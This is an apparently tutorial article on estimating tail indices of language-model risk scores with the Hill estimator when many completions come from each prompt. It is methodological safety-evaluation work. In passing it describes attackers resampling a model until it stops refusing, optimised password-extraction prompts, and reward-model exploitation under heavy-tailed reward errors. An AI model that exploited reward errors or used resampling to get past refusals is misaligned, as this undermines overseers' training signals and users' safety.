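# Estimating a tail index when extreme scores cluster: the Hill estimator under dependence and repeated sampling

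## What the Hill estimator assumes and how repeated sampling breaks it

The Hill estimator uses the largest observations in a sample to measure how heavy a distribution's upper tail is, meaning how slowly the probability of a large value falls as the value grows. The result is a single number, the tail index γ. Hill derived the estimator in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution* (1975) without assuming anything about the distribution below the tail. Insurance, finance and telecommunications all work with heavy-tailed data, according to *How to Make a Hill Plot* (Drees, de Haan and Resnick, 2000). In 2024, Kwa and colleagues applied the estimator to two reward models, which rate a language model's answers.

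An analyst estimates γ to extrapolate to levels rarer, sometimes far rarer, than the sample shows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that an evaluation set usually holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model handles billions a day.

The usual error formula for the Hill estimator assumes independent observations. Evaluations that draw many answers from each prompt do not supply them.

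### Power-law tails

A distribution has a power-law tail if, for large x,

P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−1/γ)

where C is a constant and γ is positive. The exact definition is slightly looser. It replaces C with a slowly varying function L(x), one for which L(tx)/L(t) tends to 1 as t grows, whatever the value of x. A logarithm qualifies, for example.

A larger γ means a heavier tail. Doubling the level divides the probability of exceeding it by four at γ = 0.5, where the exponent is −2, but only by two at γ = 1. Many texts use the tail exponent α = 1/γ instead. In the normal and exponential distributions, the probability falls faster than any power of x, and by convention their tail index γ is zero.

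### The estimator and its error under independence

Sort the n observations from largest to smallest, X(1) ≥ X(2) ≥ … ≥ X(n), and choose how many of them, k, to treat as extreme. The next value down, X(k+1), serves as the threshold u. The k values above it are the exceedances. The Hill estimate is the average of their log ratios to the threshold, in natural logarithms:

γ̂ = (1/k) · [log(X(1)/u) + log(X(2)/u) + … + log(X(k)/u)]

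In an invented example, the six highest scores in a larger sample are 40, 25, 20, 16, 12 and 10, and k = 5. The threshold is 10, and the ratios of the other five scores to it are 4, 2.5, 2, 1.6 and 1.2. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.386, 0.916, 0.693, 0.470 and 0.182, which add up to about 3.65. Dividing by five gives γ̂ = 0.73. In a tail with this index, doubling the level divides the probability of exceeding it by about 2.6.

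If the tail is an exact power law above u, then given that X exceeds u, the chance that log(X/u) exceeds t is P(X > u·e^t) / P(X > u) = e^(−t/γ). The log ratio therefore has an exponential distribution with mean γ, so each one is a noisy measurement of γ and averaging them gives an estimate. Drees and colleagues note that for a Pareto distribution, which is a power law all the way down to its lowest value, the Hill estimator based on all the observations is also the maximum likelihood estimator.

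The log ratios are exponential with mean γ, so their standard deviation is also γ. Each therefore has variance γ², and the average of k independent ones has variance γ²/k. Formally, √k(γ̂ − γ) tends to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance γ². The standard error is therefore γ/√k. For γ = 0.5 and k = 200 it is 0.035, and a 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 0.57.

Extrapolation increases the relative uncertainty in that interval, because γ appears in an exponent. If 1% of scores exceed u, then under the power law 100 in a million exceed 10u when γ = 0.5. That number is 47 at the lower end of the interval and 176 at the upper end.

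The normal limit depends on how k is chosen. Haeusler and Teugels (1985), in *On Asymptotic Normality of Hill's Estimator for the Exponent of Regular Variation*, proved it for a k that grows at a suitable rate with the sample size. If k is too large, the "extreme" values include some from the part of the distribution where the power law is a poor approximation. Drees and colleagues split the estimate into the true γ, a random error of size γ/√k, and a bias that depends on how far down the sample the analyst reaches. Centring the normal limit on the true γ essentially requires a further assumption about how fast the tail settles into a power law, the second-order condition that *Generalized Rényi statistics* (2024) describes.

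The calculation uses independence only once, to replace the variance of a sum with the sum of the variances. If the log ratios tend to be high or low together, their covariances are positive and γ²/k understates the estimator's variance. Recent theory still often assumes independence. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) studies the estimator's error at finite sample sizes under an assumption it calls "very weak", that the observations are independent and come from a distribution with a power-law tail. Independence is the strong part of that assumption when the observations are repeated answers to one prompt.

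Statisticians met this problem long ago in time series, where one extreme day tends to follow another. Drees (2007) explains in *Some aspects of extreme value statistics under serial dependence* that estimators built for independent data remain usable there, but the analyst has to account for the dependence when assessing their accuracy. The Hill estimator still converges to γ for a broad range of dependent processes, but error bars calculated as if the data were independent are no longer valid.

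### Which scores qualify

The score must have an approximately power-law tail above the threshold. A score with a ceiling, such as a probability between 0 and 1 or a judge's mark on a five-level scale, has no such tail.

The formula still returns a number. Suppose a judge can give only the marks 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and that 150 completions receive a 1 and at least 51 receive 0.75. With k = 200, the threshold is 0.75 and γ̂ = 0.22, a value that depends only on the spacing of the marks and the number of completions that received a 1.

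*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example of the ceiling problem in real data. Zhou had four language models each complete the same 30,000 prompts once, and scored the completions with a toxicity classifier that outputs a probability. He then estimated the tail index with a generalized Pareto fit, a related method that, unlike the Hill estimator, can return negative values. The estimates for the top 5% of the raw probabilities ranged from about 0.9 to 1.2, which would indicate very heavy tails. After he converted each probability s to log(s/(1−s)), a scale with no ceiling, the estimates for the top 1% were between −0.18 and 0.00. The two fits use different thresholds, but the raw-scale fit also failed a goodness-of-fit test for three of the four models, while the fit to the converted scores passed for all four.

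An unbounded score does not necessarily have a power-law tail. Zhou also tried an unbounded score, the average improbability of the completion's words under a second model, and the fit failed for every model. Kwa and colleagues also used reward scores with no upper limit, and concluded that the tails were light in practice. There is little evidence that any common language-model score has a power-law tail, so an analyst should check for one before computing γ̂.

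### How repeated sampling makes scores dependent

A language model draws each token, roughly a word, from a probability distribution, and a setting called the temperature controls how spread out that distribution is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can produce a different answer on every request.

In an evaluation with repeated sampling, the evaluators choose m prompts and request r completions of each at a non-zero temperature. A classifier or judge model then gives each completion one score, where a higher score means a riskier completion. This produces n = m × r scores.

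Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a large design of this kind in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five models and drew 10,000 completions per request at temperature 1.0, more than three million per model. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely output was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 attempts the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Their judge uses the five-level scale above, so the data can show how often harm occurs but are unsuited to a Hill estimate. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled completion shows a specified behaviour, and they too found many prompts where it is small but above zero.

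Each of a prompt's r completions comes from a separate request, with the same settings and no access to the other completions, so for a fixed prompt the r scores are independent draws from one distribution. To generalise to prompts outside the test, however, the analyst must treat the prompts as random draws from a larger population, and then scores from the same prompt are no longer independent. The completions share the prompt's topic and difficulty, so one very high score makes another from the same prompt more likely.

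Let p be the probability that a completion of a given prompt scores above u; p varies from prompt to prompt. Two completions of one randomly drawn prompt both score above u with probability E[p²]. If their scores were independent, this probability would be (E[p])². The difference is the variance of p across prompts, which is zero only if every prompt is equally likely to produce an extreme score. Suppose 2% of prompts have p = 0.5 and the rest have p = 0. A completion picked at random scores above u 1% of the time. If it does, a second completion of the same prompt scores above u half the time.

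Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same structure for average scores. He treats the questions in an evaluation as draws from an unseen "super-population" and writes each score as the question's own mean plus noise. Resampling a question reduces the noise but doesn't change the question's mean. A standard error that pools the answers to all questions is therefore "inconsistent", and he recommends averaging within each question first and computing the error across those averages. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses an older name for the mistake, pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units.

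The dependence is simpler here than in a time series, where neighbouring days resemble each other more than distant ones do. The completions of a prompt have no meaningful order, so any two of them are related to the same degree. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a regression model with the equivalent pattern for groups of related questions, in which each group has a random shift shared by all its members.

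The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the error by only a tenth. Both results concern average scores, with related questions as the groups. The Hill estimate is also an average, of log ratios, so the same objection applies. But these figures don't indicate how large its correction would be, because only the prompts that reach the extremes enter that average.

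### The same 200 scores from 200 prompts and from four

Suppose two evaluations each use 200 prompts and 100 completions per prompt, giving 20,000 scores per evaluation, and the 201 highest scores are the same in both. In evaluation A, each prompt produces one of the top 200 scores. In evaluation B, four prompts produce 50 each and the other 196 produce none.

| | Evaluation A | Evaluation B |
|---|---|---|
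| Prompts behind the top 200 scores | 200 | 4 |
| Top scores per contributing prompt | 1 | 50 |
| Hill estimate γ̂ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard error from γ̂/√k | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Share of the top scores from any one contributing prompt | 0.5% | 25% |

The estimates agree because the Hill formula uses only the ordered values. Neither the formula nor its usual standard error, γ̂/√k, accounts for which prompt produced each value.

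Leaving out one contributing prompt while keeping u fixed removes one value in A and 50 in B. In A, the estimate moves by roughly 0.01 even if that value is the largest, with a log ratio of about 3. In B, if the average log ratios within the four prompts are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the estimate is 0.5. It drops to 0.33 without the last prompt and rises to 0.60 without the first, and both values lie outside the formula's interval of 0.43 to 0.57. A fresh draw of 200 prompts from the same population could easily include two contributing prompts, or seven, with different averages.

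More completions would make the formula more misleading. If B's evaluators raise r from 100 to 1,000 and keep the threshold, they collect about 2,000 exceedances and the formula's standard error falls to 0.011, but the exceedances still come from the same four prompts.

B would be less troubling if the log ratios had the same distribution for all four prompts, so that the prompt affected how often completions exceeded u but not by how much. Leaving out one prompt would then hardly change the estimate. The loss of precision depends on how similar in size the exceedances from the same prompt are, so correcting the variance requires more than the extremal index, the standard measure of how strongly extremes cluster. With only four prompts, an analyst would struggle to tell whether the distributions are the same.

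Real evaluations vary widely in this respect. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B produced at least one harmful completion for 99.5% of the requests. Olmo-3-7B did so for 17.9%, so about 56 of the 313 requests accounted for all the harmful completions among more than three million. Those counts don't show how evenly the harmful completions were spread over the 56, but Jones and colleagues report that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

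## Decide which tail is to be estimated

An evaluation with m prompts and r completions per prompt produces an m × r table of scores. An analyst can estimate at least four tails from that table, and they need not share a tail index. In the example below, one is light and the other three follow a power law with γ = 0.5. The choice of tail also determines which observations count as independent, so the analyst has to make it before calculating any error.

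### Four targets

The pooled tail describes the score of a random completion to a random prompt. It is relevant to questions about volume, such as how many of the next billion responses will score above a given level. Prompts are the independent units, and the r completions to each prompt are repeated measurements within a unit. If r = 1, each score is its own unit.

The tail for one fixed prompt describes the extreme scores that occur when people send the same request repeatedly. A developer might want to estimate it for a request already known to be dangerous and widely circulated. Completions are the independent units here, so the standard error γ/√k holds if the prompt's scores have a power-law tail. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) place the work of Angell and colleagues in this category because that work holds each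 prompt fixed and varies only the sampling.

The prompt maximum is the highest of a prompt's r scores. Its tail matters when a user sends each request r times and keeps the worst answer, as attackers do when they resample until the model stops refusing. Each prompt contributes one value, and those values are independent. The target depends on r, so an analyst with the highest of 20 scores needs a further assumption to predict the highest of 1,000.

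A prompt-level risk is a single number that summarises all the scores a prompt could produce, such as its mean score or elicitation probability. The tail of that number across prompts shows how dangerous the worst prompt in deployment is likely to be, and the prompt is again the independent unit. Jones and colleagues forecast this tail with a method that Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) describe in detail in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The method converts each prompt's probability p of the unwanted behaviour to −log(−log p), which has no ceiling, and plots the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above each value against that value. A straight line through the highest points, usually ten, then gives the value that one prompt in n should exceed, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment. If the behaviour is a particular next token, the model's output probabilities give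 p exactly. Otherwise the analyst must estimate p from completions, which adds noise.

At temperature zero, the model gives one answer per prompt, so the pooled scores, the prompt maxima and the prompt means all have the same tail. Eshra and colleagues ran all their models at temperature zero, so their probabilities reflect only variation among prompts.

### The pooled tail averages over prompts

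The pooled tail is the average of the tails of the individual prompts:

P(X > x) = E[ P(X > x | prompt) ]

Suppose the prompts fall into several types, where type j has population share w_j and tail c_j · x^(−α_j). The pooled tail is then the sum of w_j · c_j · x^(−α_j) over all types. As x grows, the term with the smallest α_j comes to dominate the sum, however small its share. The pooled γ therefore equals the largest γ among the types.

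That limit may lie far beyond the data. Suppose 99% of prompts have γ = 0.5 and 1% have γ = 1, with all scores following exact power laws from 1 upwards. The pooled index is 1, but the heavier-tailed group contributes most of the exceedances only above x = 99, a level that about one completion in 5,000 exceeds. With 20,000 scores and k = 200, the threshold is about 10.5, and roughly 90% of the exceedances come from the group with γ = 0.5. The Hill estimate is therefore about 0.55. Extrapolating with that value gives about 1,600 as the level that one completion in a million exceeds, but the true level is about 10,100.

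The sample may also miss the heavier group entirely. If the 20,000 scores come from 200 prompts, there is a 13% chance that none of the prompts belongs to that group, and then nothing in the scores would reveal the problem.

Schwarzer and Niekum built an experiment with this structure. They told a language model never to reveal a password, then gave it prompts that tried to extract the password. Only 0.32% of the prompts contained text optimised against the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually included none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually included at least one. The forecast made from the evaluation set was therefore too low. They chose the proportions to produce that failure, so the experiment doesn't show how common such mixtures are. They also tested the forecast on user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where it underestimated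 the highest probability of an offensive first word for all eleven models. A rare type of prompt could explain this, but so could a tail that curves away from the fitted line.

If the analyst treats the m prompts as fixed, the completions are independent but come from different distributions. Einmahl and He (2023), in *Extreme Value Inference for Heterogeneous Power Law Data*, prove a normal limit for the Hill estimator on such data. The estimator then measures the tail index of the average distribution, and its variance can be substantially smaller than if all the observations had the same distribution. The smaller variance applies only to statements about those m prompts, not about the population they came from.

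Differences between prompts can create a power law that no single prompt has. *Unified extreme value estimation for heterogeneous data* uses simulations to show how differences between units can generate power laws. In *Extreme value estimation for heterogeneous data* (2023), Einmahl and He observed a power law in losses across US stocks and attributed it largely to differences in the stocks' volatility.

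### A prompt factor multiplied by a fresh draw

A simple model captures this. Write each score as

X = S · Z

where S is a positive factor that all completions of a prompt share, and Z is a positive random number drawn afresh for each completion, independently of S. A prompt with a large S produces scores on a larger scale, much as a volatile stock produces larger losses.

Breiman's lemma gives the tail of the product. Suppose S has a power-law tail with exponent α, and Z has a finite moment of slightly higher order, meaning that E[Z^(α+ε)] is finite for some ε > 0. Then for large x

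P(S·Z > x) ≈ E[Z^α] · P(S > x)

The product has the same exponent as S, and Z affects only the constant. *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) gives the lemma under these conditions. Breiman originally stated it for exponents between 0 and 1, according to *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector and its applications* (2024). *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions* (Engelke, Opitz and Wadsworth, 2018) notes that a finite E[Z^α] is enough if the tail of S is close to C·x^(−α), with no slowly varying factor. *Foundations of regular variation on topological spaces* (2025) extends the result to vector-valued Z, so the r scores of a prompt, taken together, also keep the exponent α.

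The reasoning is short when P(S > s) = s^(−α) for all s ≥ 1. For a draw Z = z with z ≤ x, the product exceeds x when S exceeds x/z, which has probability (x/z)^(−α) = z^α · x^(−α). Averaging over z gives E[Z^α] · x^(−α), since the moment condition makes draws above x too rare to matter.

The lemma works equally well with S and Z exchanged, and this produces two regimes.

In the prompt-driven regime, S has the heavier tail and sets γ. The most extreme scores come from prompts with a very large S, and such a prompt is likely to produce several of them.

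In the completion-driven regime, Z has the heavier tail and determines γ. The most extreme scores come from exceptional draws, which can occur on any prompt but are more likely on prompts with a larger S. The pooled tail is E[S^α] · P(Z > x), where α is now the exponent of Z. Each fixed prompt has the same γ as the pool, so an analyst could estimate γ by sampling one prompt many times, which would give the wrong answer in the prompt-driven regime.

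Engelke and colleagues analyse the same model as a general way to build dependent variables. Their results imply that, as the threshold rises, the probability that a second completion exceeds it, given that the first does, tends to a positive number in the prompt-driven regime and to zero in the completion-driven regime.

The conditional probability that a second completion of the same prompt exceeds x, given that the first does, can approach zero slowly. Suppose Z has exponent 2 and S has exponent 3. One completion exceeds x with probability of order x^(−2). Two completions of the same prompt most likely both exceed x when S is about as large as x, which has probability of order x^(−3). The conditional probability therefore falls like 1/x, the square root of the exceedance probability. Raising the threshold until exceedances are a hundred times rarer reduces the conditional probability only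 tenfold, so data from the completion-driven regime can show considerable clustering at any threshold an evaluation can reach.

If S and Z have the same exponent, Engelke and colleagues find that either limit is possible, depending on finer details of the two tails. For instance, when both are exact power laws with exponent 2, P(X > x) is x^(−2) · (1 + 2·log x), and the conditional probability falls to zero only as fast as 1/log x. Few samples would be large enough to distinguish such a slow decline from a positive limit.

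The model is restrictive because it lets a prompt change only the scale of its scores. A real prompt might draw mostly refusals and an occasional very harmful answer, which would change the shape of the score distribution. A more general version lets a prompt's Z values depend on each other. Models of this type can reproduce every limiting pattern of joint extremes, according to *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* (2026).

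### A running example

Let P(S > s) = 1/s² for s ≥ 1, so that S has α = 2. Let Z be exponential with mean 1, and let r = 20. Every moment of an exponential variable is finite, so Breiman's lemma applies and the example is prompt-driven. Since E[Z²] = 2, the pooled tail is about 2/x². The exact expression is

P(X > x) = (2/x²) · [1 − (1 + x)·e^(−x)]

At x = 10, a level that 2% of completions exceed, the bracket differs from 1 by only 0.05%. Data rarely follow a power law this closely in practice.

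The four targets have these tails:

| Target | Tail probability at large x | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Random completion to a random prompt | 2/x² | 0.5 |
| Completion to one fixed prompt with factor s | e^(−x/s) | 0 |
| Highest of a prompt's 20 completions | 14.5/x² | 0.5 |
| Mean score of a prompt | 1/x² | 0.5 |

The highest of a prompt's 20 scores is S times the highest of 20 exponential draws. The square of that highest draw averages 14.5, compared with 2 for a single draw, so the maximum has the same tail index as a single completion's score but is about seven times as likely to exceed a high level. A prompt's mean score over unlimited completions is S.

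Unlike the other tails, the tail for a fixed prompt is light, because the scores are exponential. The Hill formula still returns a positive number. It gives about 0.18 for the top 1% of a very large sample from one prompt and about 0.10 for the top 0.01%, and the estimate keeps falling towards zero as the threshold rises. An analyst who pooled prompts would instead see the estimate settle at 0.5.

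The probability p that a completion exceeds a level u is a different prompt-level risk. It cannot exceed 1, so it has no power-law tail. In this example p = e^(−u/S). Jones and colleagues use the scale −log(−log p), which here equals log S − log u. On that scale, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a value falls along an exact straight line, as their forecast assumes, with slope −2. γ = 0.5 is the reciprocal of the line's steepness. If Z had a power-law tail, the line would bend.

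### Fixed prompt sets and the choice of weights

Many evaluations reuse a fixed list of prompts. Suppose the evaluators in the running example keep the same 200 prompts and increase r without limit. The tail of their pooled scores is an average of 200 exponential tails, which has γ = 0, although the population has γ = 0.5. In a typical set of 200 prompts, the largest S is about 17. Roughly 14 in a million completions from such a set score above 100, compared with 200 in a million for the population. Sampling more completions would make the estimate of 14 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 200, because the missing high scores come from prompts that aren't on the list.

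A fixed list of prompts is enough for some purposes, such as comparing two versions of a model on a single benchmark. To generalise beyond the list, the analyst needs to specify a population of prompts and sample from it at random. Angell and colleagues deliberately used only harmful requests, which aren't a random sample of what users ask.

Expected use can differ from the evaluation sample in a known way. If a type of prompt makes up a fraction f of deployment traffic and a fraction g of the evaluation, each of its completions should receive weight w = f/g. The weighted pooled tail is the fraction of weight above x, and the Hill estimator becomes a weighted average over the exceedances:

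γ̂ = Σ w_i · log(X_i/u) / Σ w_i

Alfons and Holzer's R implementation accepts sample weights. In the earlier evaluation B, suppose the prompt with an average log ratio of 1.0 is one tenth as common in deployment as each of the other three contributing prompts. Weighting the prompts by how common they are then lowers the estimate at the same threshold from 0.50 to 0.35.

Weights can change the true index as well as the estimate. Suppose users in the running example send each prompt with frequency proportional to 1/S, so the riskiest prompts are used least often. The weighted tail of S is then 1/s³, and γ drops from 0.5 to 0.33. The rate of completions that exceed 100 falls from 200 in a million to about 6 in a million. Weights that stay between two positive limits can't change the exponent, though they still change the constant.

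Weighting helps only if the sample contains every relevant type of prompt and the analyst knows how common each type is. Small errors in the assumed distribution of prompts can cause large errors in the tail estimate. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two score distributions can be very close by standard measures of distance and still differ by an arbitrarily large amount at a high enough quantile. In the password game, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when they drew the evaluation prompts from only the mildest of four families and the deployment prompts from the other families.

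Eshra and colleagues generated prompts from a mathematically defined distribution based on a second language model, and measured how often the tested model gave extremely long or repetitive answers. The probabilities varied substantially with the choice of second model. Eshra and colleagues treat each probability as a property of the tested model and the prompt distribution together, and warn against reading it as an estimate of how common the behaviour is in deployment. An estimated tail index, such as γ̂ = 0.5, likewise has to be reported with the population of prompts it refers to.

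### The reward-model tails of *Catastrophic Goodhart*

An early use of the Hill estimator on language-model scores shows how much the tail being estimated depends on the sampling. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to get high scores from a reward model. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail if those errors are heavy-tailed. Some models could then get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty while being no more useful than the original.

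The theorem concerns the distribution of reward over everything the original model produces. In practice, the relevant tail is pooled across prompts drawn from the training distribution. To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues collected two kinds of sample and drew Hill plots, which show γ̂ at many thresholds. A power law should produce a stretch where the plot is roughly flat.

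The first sample consisted of 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, each token chosen uniformly at random. No prompt or language model was used, so the sequences were independent. The main text and the captions differ on which models scored them, but the captions name a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia scores looked approximately normal. For Starling, the Hill plot settled near 0.20 at high values and fluctuated at lower ones. Kwa and colleagues called the Starling result ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

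An estimate of 0.20 is weak evidence of a power law, since the top 1% of exponential scores gives 0.18. The estimate also depends on where the scale's zero is. Scores from a reward model trained on comparisons between answers have no natural zero, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change which answer the model prefers, but it does change the Hill estimate. Adding 10 to each of the six scores in the first worked example lowers γ̂ from 0.73 to 0.45. The effect shrinks to zero as the threshold increases, but it can be large at the thresholds an analyst can use.

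The second sample is closer to ordinary use. Llama 2 7B-chat generated 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens at temperature 1, each starting with five random tokens, and Starling scored them. The scores looked approximately normal and the Hill plot never stabilized, so Kwa and colleagues found no evidence of a heavy tail.

Kwa and colleagues don't state whether they drew five new tokens for each sequence or used the same five throughout. If they drew new tokens, the sample has 16,000 prompts and r = 1. The target is the pooled tail, the scores are independent, and the usual standard error needs no correction for clustering. If they reused the same tokens, the target is the tail for a single fixed prompt. The first reading seems more natural, but the difference would be decisive in the prompt-driven regime, because a single prompt can have a light tail when the population has a heavy one.

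Even on the first reading, the prompts are random openings, not user requests, and the rewards they lead to may vary less than those from real requests. If a heavy tail came from a rare type of request, this sample would probably not include that type. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues found are therefore good evidence about Starling's scores on text generated from random openings, but much weaker evidence about its scores on training prompts.

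They also searched directly for high-reward token sequences, since sampling rarely reaches the extremes. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the original model's output. A search like this can show that high scores exist, but it doesn't estimate any of the four tails, because it selects sequences for their reward. Eshra and colleagues make the same objection to automated red teaming, which looks for prompts that make a model fail.

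Zhou's toxicity study also estimates a pooled tail with r = 1. This design avoids clustering but reveals only the distribution of the product S·Z. To tell whether a heavy tail came from the prompts or the draws, an analyst would have to sample at least some prompts more than once.

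## Measure how far the extremes concentrate on a few prompts

The Hill formula ignores the difference between evaluations A and B. To see it, an analyst has to count the exceedances from each prompt. Two numbers summarise the counts. The extremal index θ compares the number of prompts with exceedances to the total number of exceedances, and the conditional exceedance probability χ measures how often two completions of one prompt are both extreme.

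### The extremal index

Suppose n scores are independent and the level u_n rises with n so that the expected number of scores above it, n · P(X > u_n), approaches a fixed number τ. The chance that no score exceeds u_n is then about (1 − τ/n)^n, which tends to e^(−τ). For τ = 3, this limit is about 5%.

Dependence leaves the expected number of exceedances unchanged but makes them arrive together, so samples with no exceedances become more common. A sequence of scores has extremal index θ if

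P(max(X₁, …, X_n) ≤ u_n) → exp(−θτ) when n · P(X > u_n) → τ

Berghaus and Bücher (2016), in *Weak convergence of a pseudo maximum likelihood estimator for the extremal index*, state this definition for stationary time series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. They trace the theory to Leadbetter (1983) and several later papers. The index θ lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 for independent data.

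We can see why θ is one over the mean cluster size by counting clusters. Suppose exceedances arrive in clusters, separate clusters are nearly independent, and a sample contains c clusters on average. The number of clusters is then approximately Poisson, so the probability that a sample has none is about e^(−c). By the definition of θ, this probability is e^(−θτ), so c = θτ. A sample therefore has an average of τ exceedances spread over θτ clusters, which gives a mean cluster size of 1/θ.

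For a time series, this argument needs conditions on the dependence. Berghaus and Bücher assume, among other things, that distant stretches of the series are nearly independent at high levels and that the number of exceedances in a cluster has a limiting distribution. Evaluations with repeated sampling are simpler because the prompts are independent and no prompt can produce more than r exceedances.

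### The index for prompts with r completions

Let M be the highest of a prompt's r scores. All m prompts stay at or below u with probability [1 − P(M > u)]^m, which is close to exp(−m · P(M > u)) when u is high. The expected number of exceedances is τ = m · r · P(X > u). Setting m · P(M > u) equal to θτ gives

θ_r(u) = P(M > u) / (r · P(X > u))

A prompt produces r · P(X > u) exceedances on average, and at least one with probability P(M > u). Dividing the first by the second gives the mean number of exceedances among prompts that produce any, which is exactly 1/θ_r(u) at every threshold, not only in the limit.

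The index can't exceed 1, because the chance that at least one of r scores exceeds u is at most r times the chance for one score. It can't fall below 1/r, because the maximum is at least as likely to exceed u as any single score. It equals 1/r when each prompt's completions either all exceed u or all stay below it.

The estimate of θ_r(u) is the number of prompts with at least one exceedance divided by the number of exceedances. Evaluation A gives 200/200 = 1, and evaluation B gives 4/200 = 0.02, where the lowest possible value is 0.01. This ratio works because every completion is labeled with its prompt, whereas time-series estimators identify clusters from the order of the observations.

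In the running example, Breiman's lemma gives the limit of θ_r. At high levels P(X > x) is 2/x², and the maximum of r scores exceeds x with probability E[(max Z)²]/x². The highest of r exponential draws has mean 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r and variance 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/r². For r = 20 these are 3.598 and 1.596, so the mean square is 3.598² + 1.596 = 14.54. The mean cluster size is 20 · 2/14.54 = 2.75, and θ is 0.36.

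The expected number of exceedances can look reassuring even when most of the information comes from a few clusters. An evaluation of this kind that averages three exceedances produces none 34% of the time, compared with 5% under independence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a related point about safety benchmarks whose prompts come from a modest number of templates. Positive correlation within a template always raises the chance of a clean result, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than the number of prompts suggests.

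The same model and the same population of prompts have a different θ_r for every r:

| Completions per prompt, r | θ_r in the running example | Mean cluster size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 7.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 34.7 |

A published θ therefore means little without r. To compare an evaluation of 100 completions per prompt with one of ten, an analyst can calculate the θ that the larger evaluation would have given with ten. If prompt i has N_i exceedances among r completions, a random subset of r′ completions misses all of them with probability C(r − N_i, r′)/C(r, r′), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected number of contributing prompts is the sum of one minus this probability over all prompts, and the expected number of exceedances is k · r′/r. For evaluation B with r′ = 10, dividing the first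 by the second gives 4/20 = 0.20, ten times the value at r = 100. Its four contributing prompts exceed u half the time, so ten completions nearly always include at least one exceedance from each.

Chance also lowers θ_r(u). If all scores are independent and a fraction q of them exceeds u, some prompts will still have two or more exceedances, and

θ_r(u) = [1 − (1 − q)^r] / (r · q)

If the scores were independent, the expected ratio of prompts with an exceedance to total exceedances would be 0.91 with r = 20 scores per prompt and the top q = 1% of scores counted as exceedances. With r = 100 and the same q, it would be 0.63, so an estimate of 0.63 in that case is no evidence of clustering. In evaluation A, each of the 200 prompts has exactly one exceedance, which is more even than independent scores would be, since only about 127 prompts would then have any. Shuffling the scores among the prompts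 and recalculating the ratio gives the same baseline without a formula. The baseline rises towards 1 as the threshold goes up, because exceedances rarely fall on the same prompt by chance once r · q is small.

### The conditional exceedance probability

χ(u) is the probability that a second completion of a prompt exceeds u, given that a first one does. If p is the prompt's own probability of exceeding u,

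χ(u) = E[p²] / E[p]

χ equals q when the scores are independent and 1 when each prompt's scores either always exceed u or never do. Unlike θ_r, χ doesn't depend on r, so it describes the model and the prompt population at a given threshold. For r = 2, θ₂ = 1 − χ/2. For larger r, θ_r also depends on higher moments of p.

The estimate comes from pairs of completions within prompts. A prompt with N_i exceedances has N_i(N_i − 1) ordered pairs in which both scores exceed u, and each exceedance belongs to r − 1 ordered pairs as the first member. With k exceedances in total,

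χ̂(u) = Σ N_i(N_i − 1) / [(r − 1) · k]

Evaluation B gives 4 · 50 · 49 / (99 · 200) = 0.49, and evaluation A gives 0. If the number of completions r_i varies by prompt, the denominator becomes Σ N_i(r_i − 1).

In the running example, two completions of a prompt both score above x when S times the smaller of their Z values exceeds x. Breiman's lemma then gives χ → E[min(Z₁, Z₂)²]/E[Z²]. The smaller of two exponential draws is exponential with mean 1/2, so its mean square is 0.5. Dividing by E[Z²] = 2 gives χ = 0.25. Once one completion has scored above a very high level, a new completion of the same prompt also does so a quarter of the time, no matter how rare such scores are.

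The clusters are uneven in size. An exceedance picked at random has (r − 1) · χ others from its prompt on average, so with r = 20 it belongs to a cluster of mean size 1 + 19 · 0.25 = 5.75. The mean over clusters is only 2.75, because a large cluster counts once in that mean but contributes many exceedances. A contributing prompt has exactly j exceedances with probability (2/j) · (1/j + … + 1/20)/14.54. About half of the contributing prompts have a single exceedance and supply 18% of the total, while the 4.5% with ten or more supply 20%.

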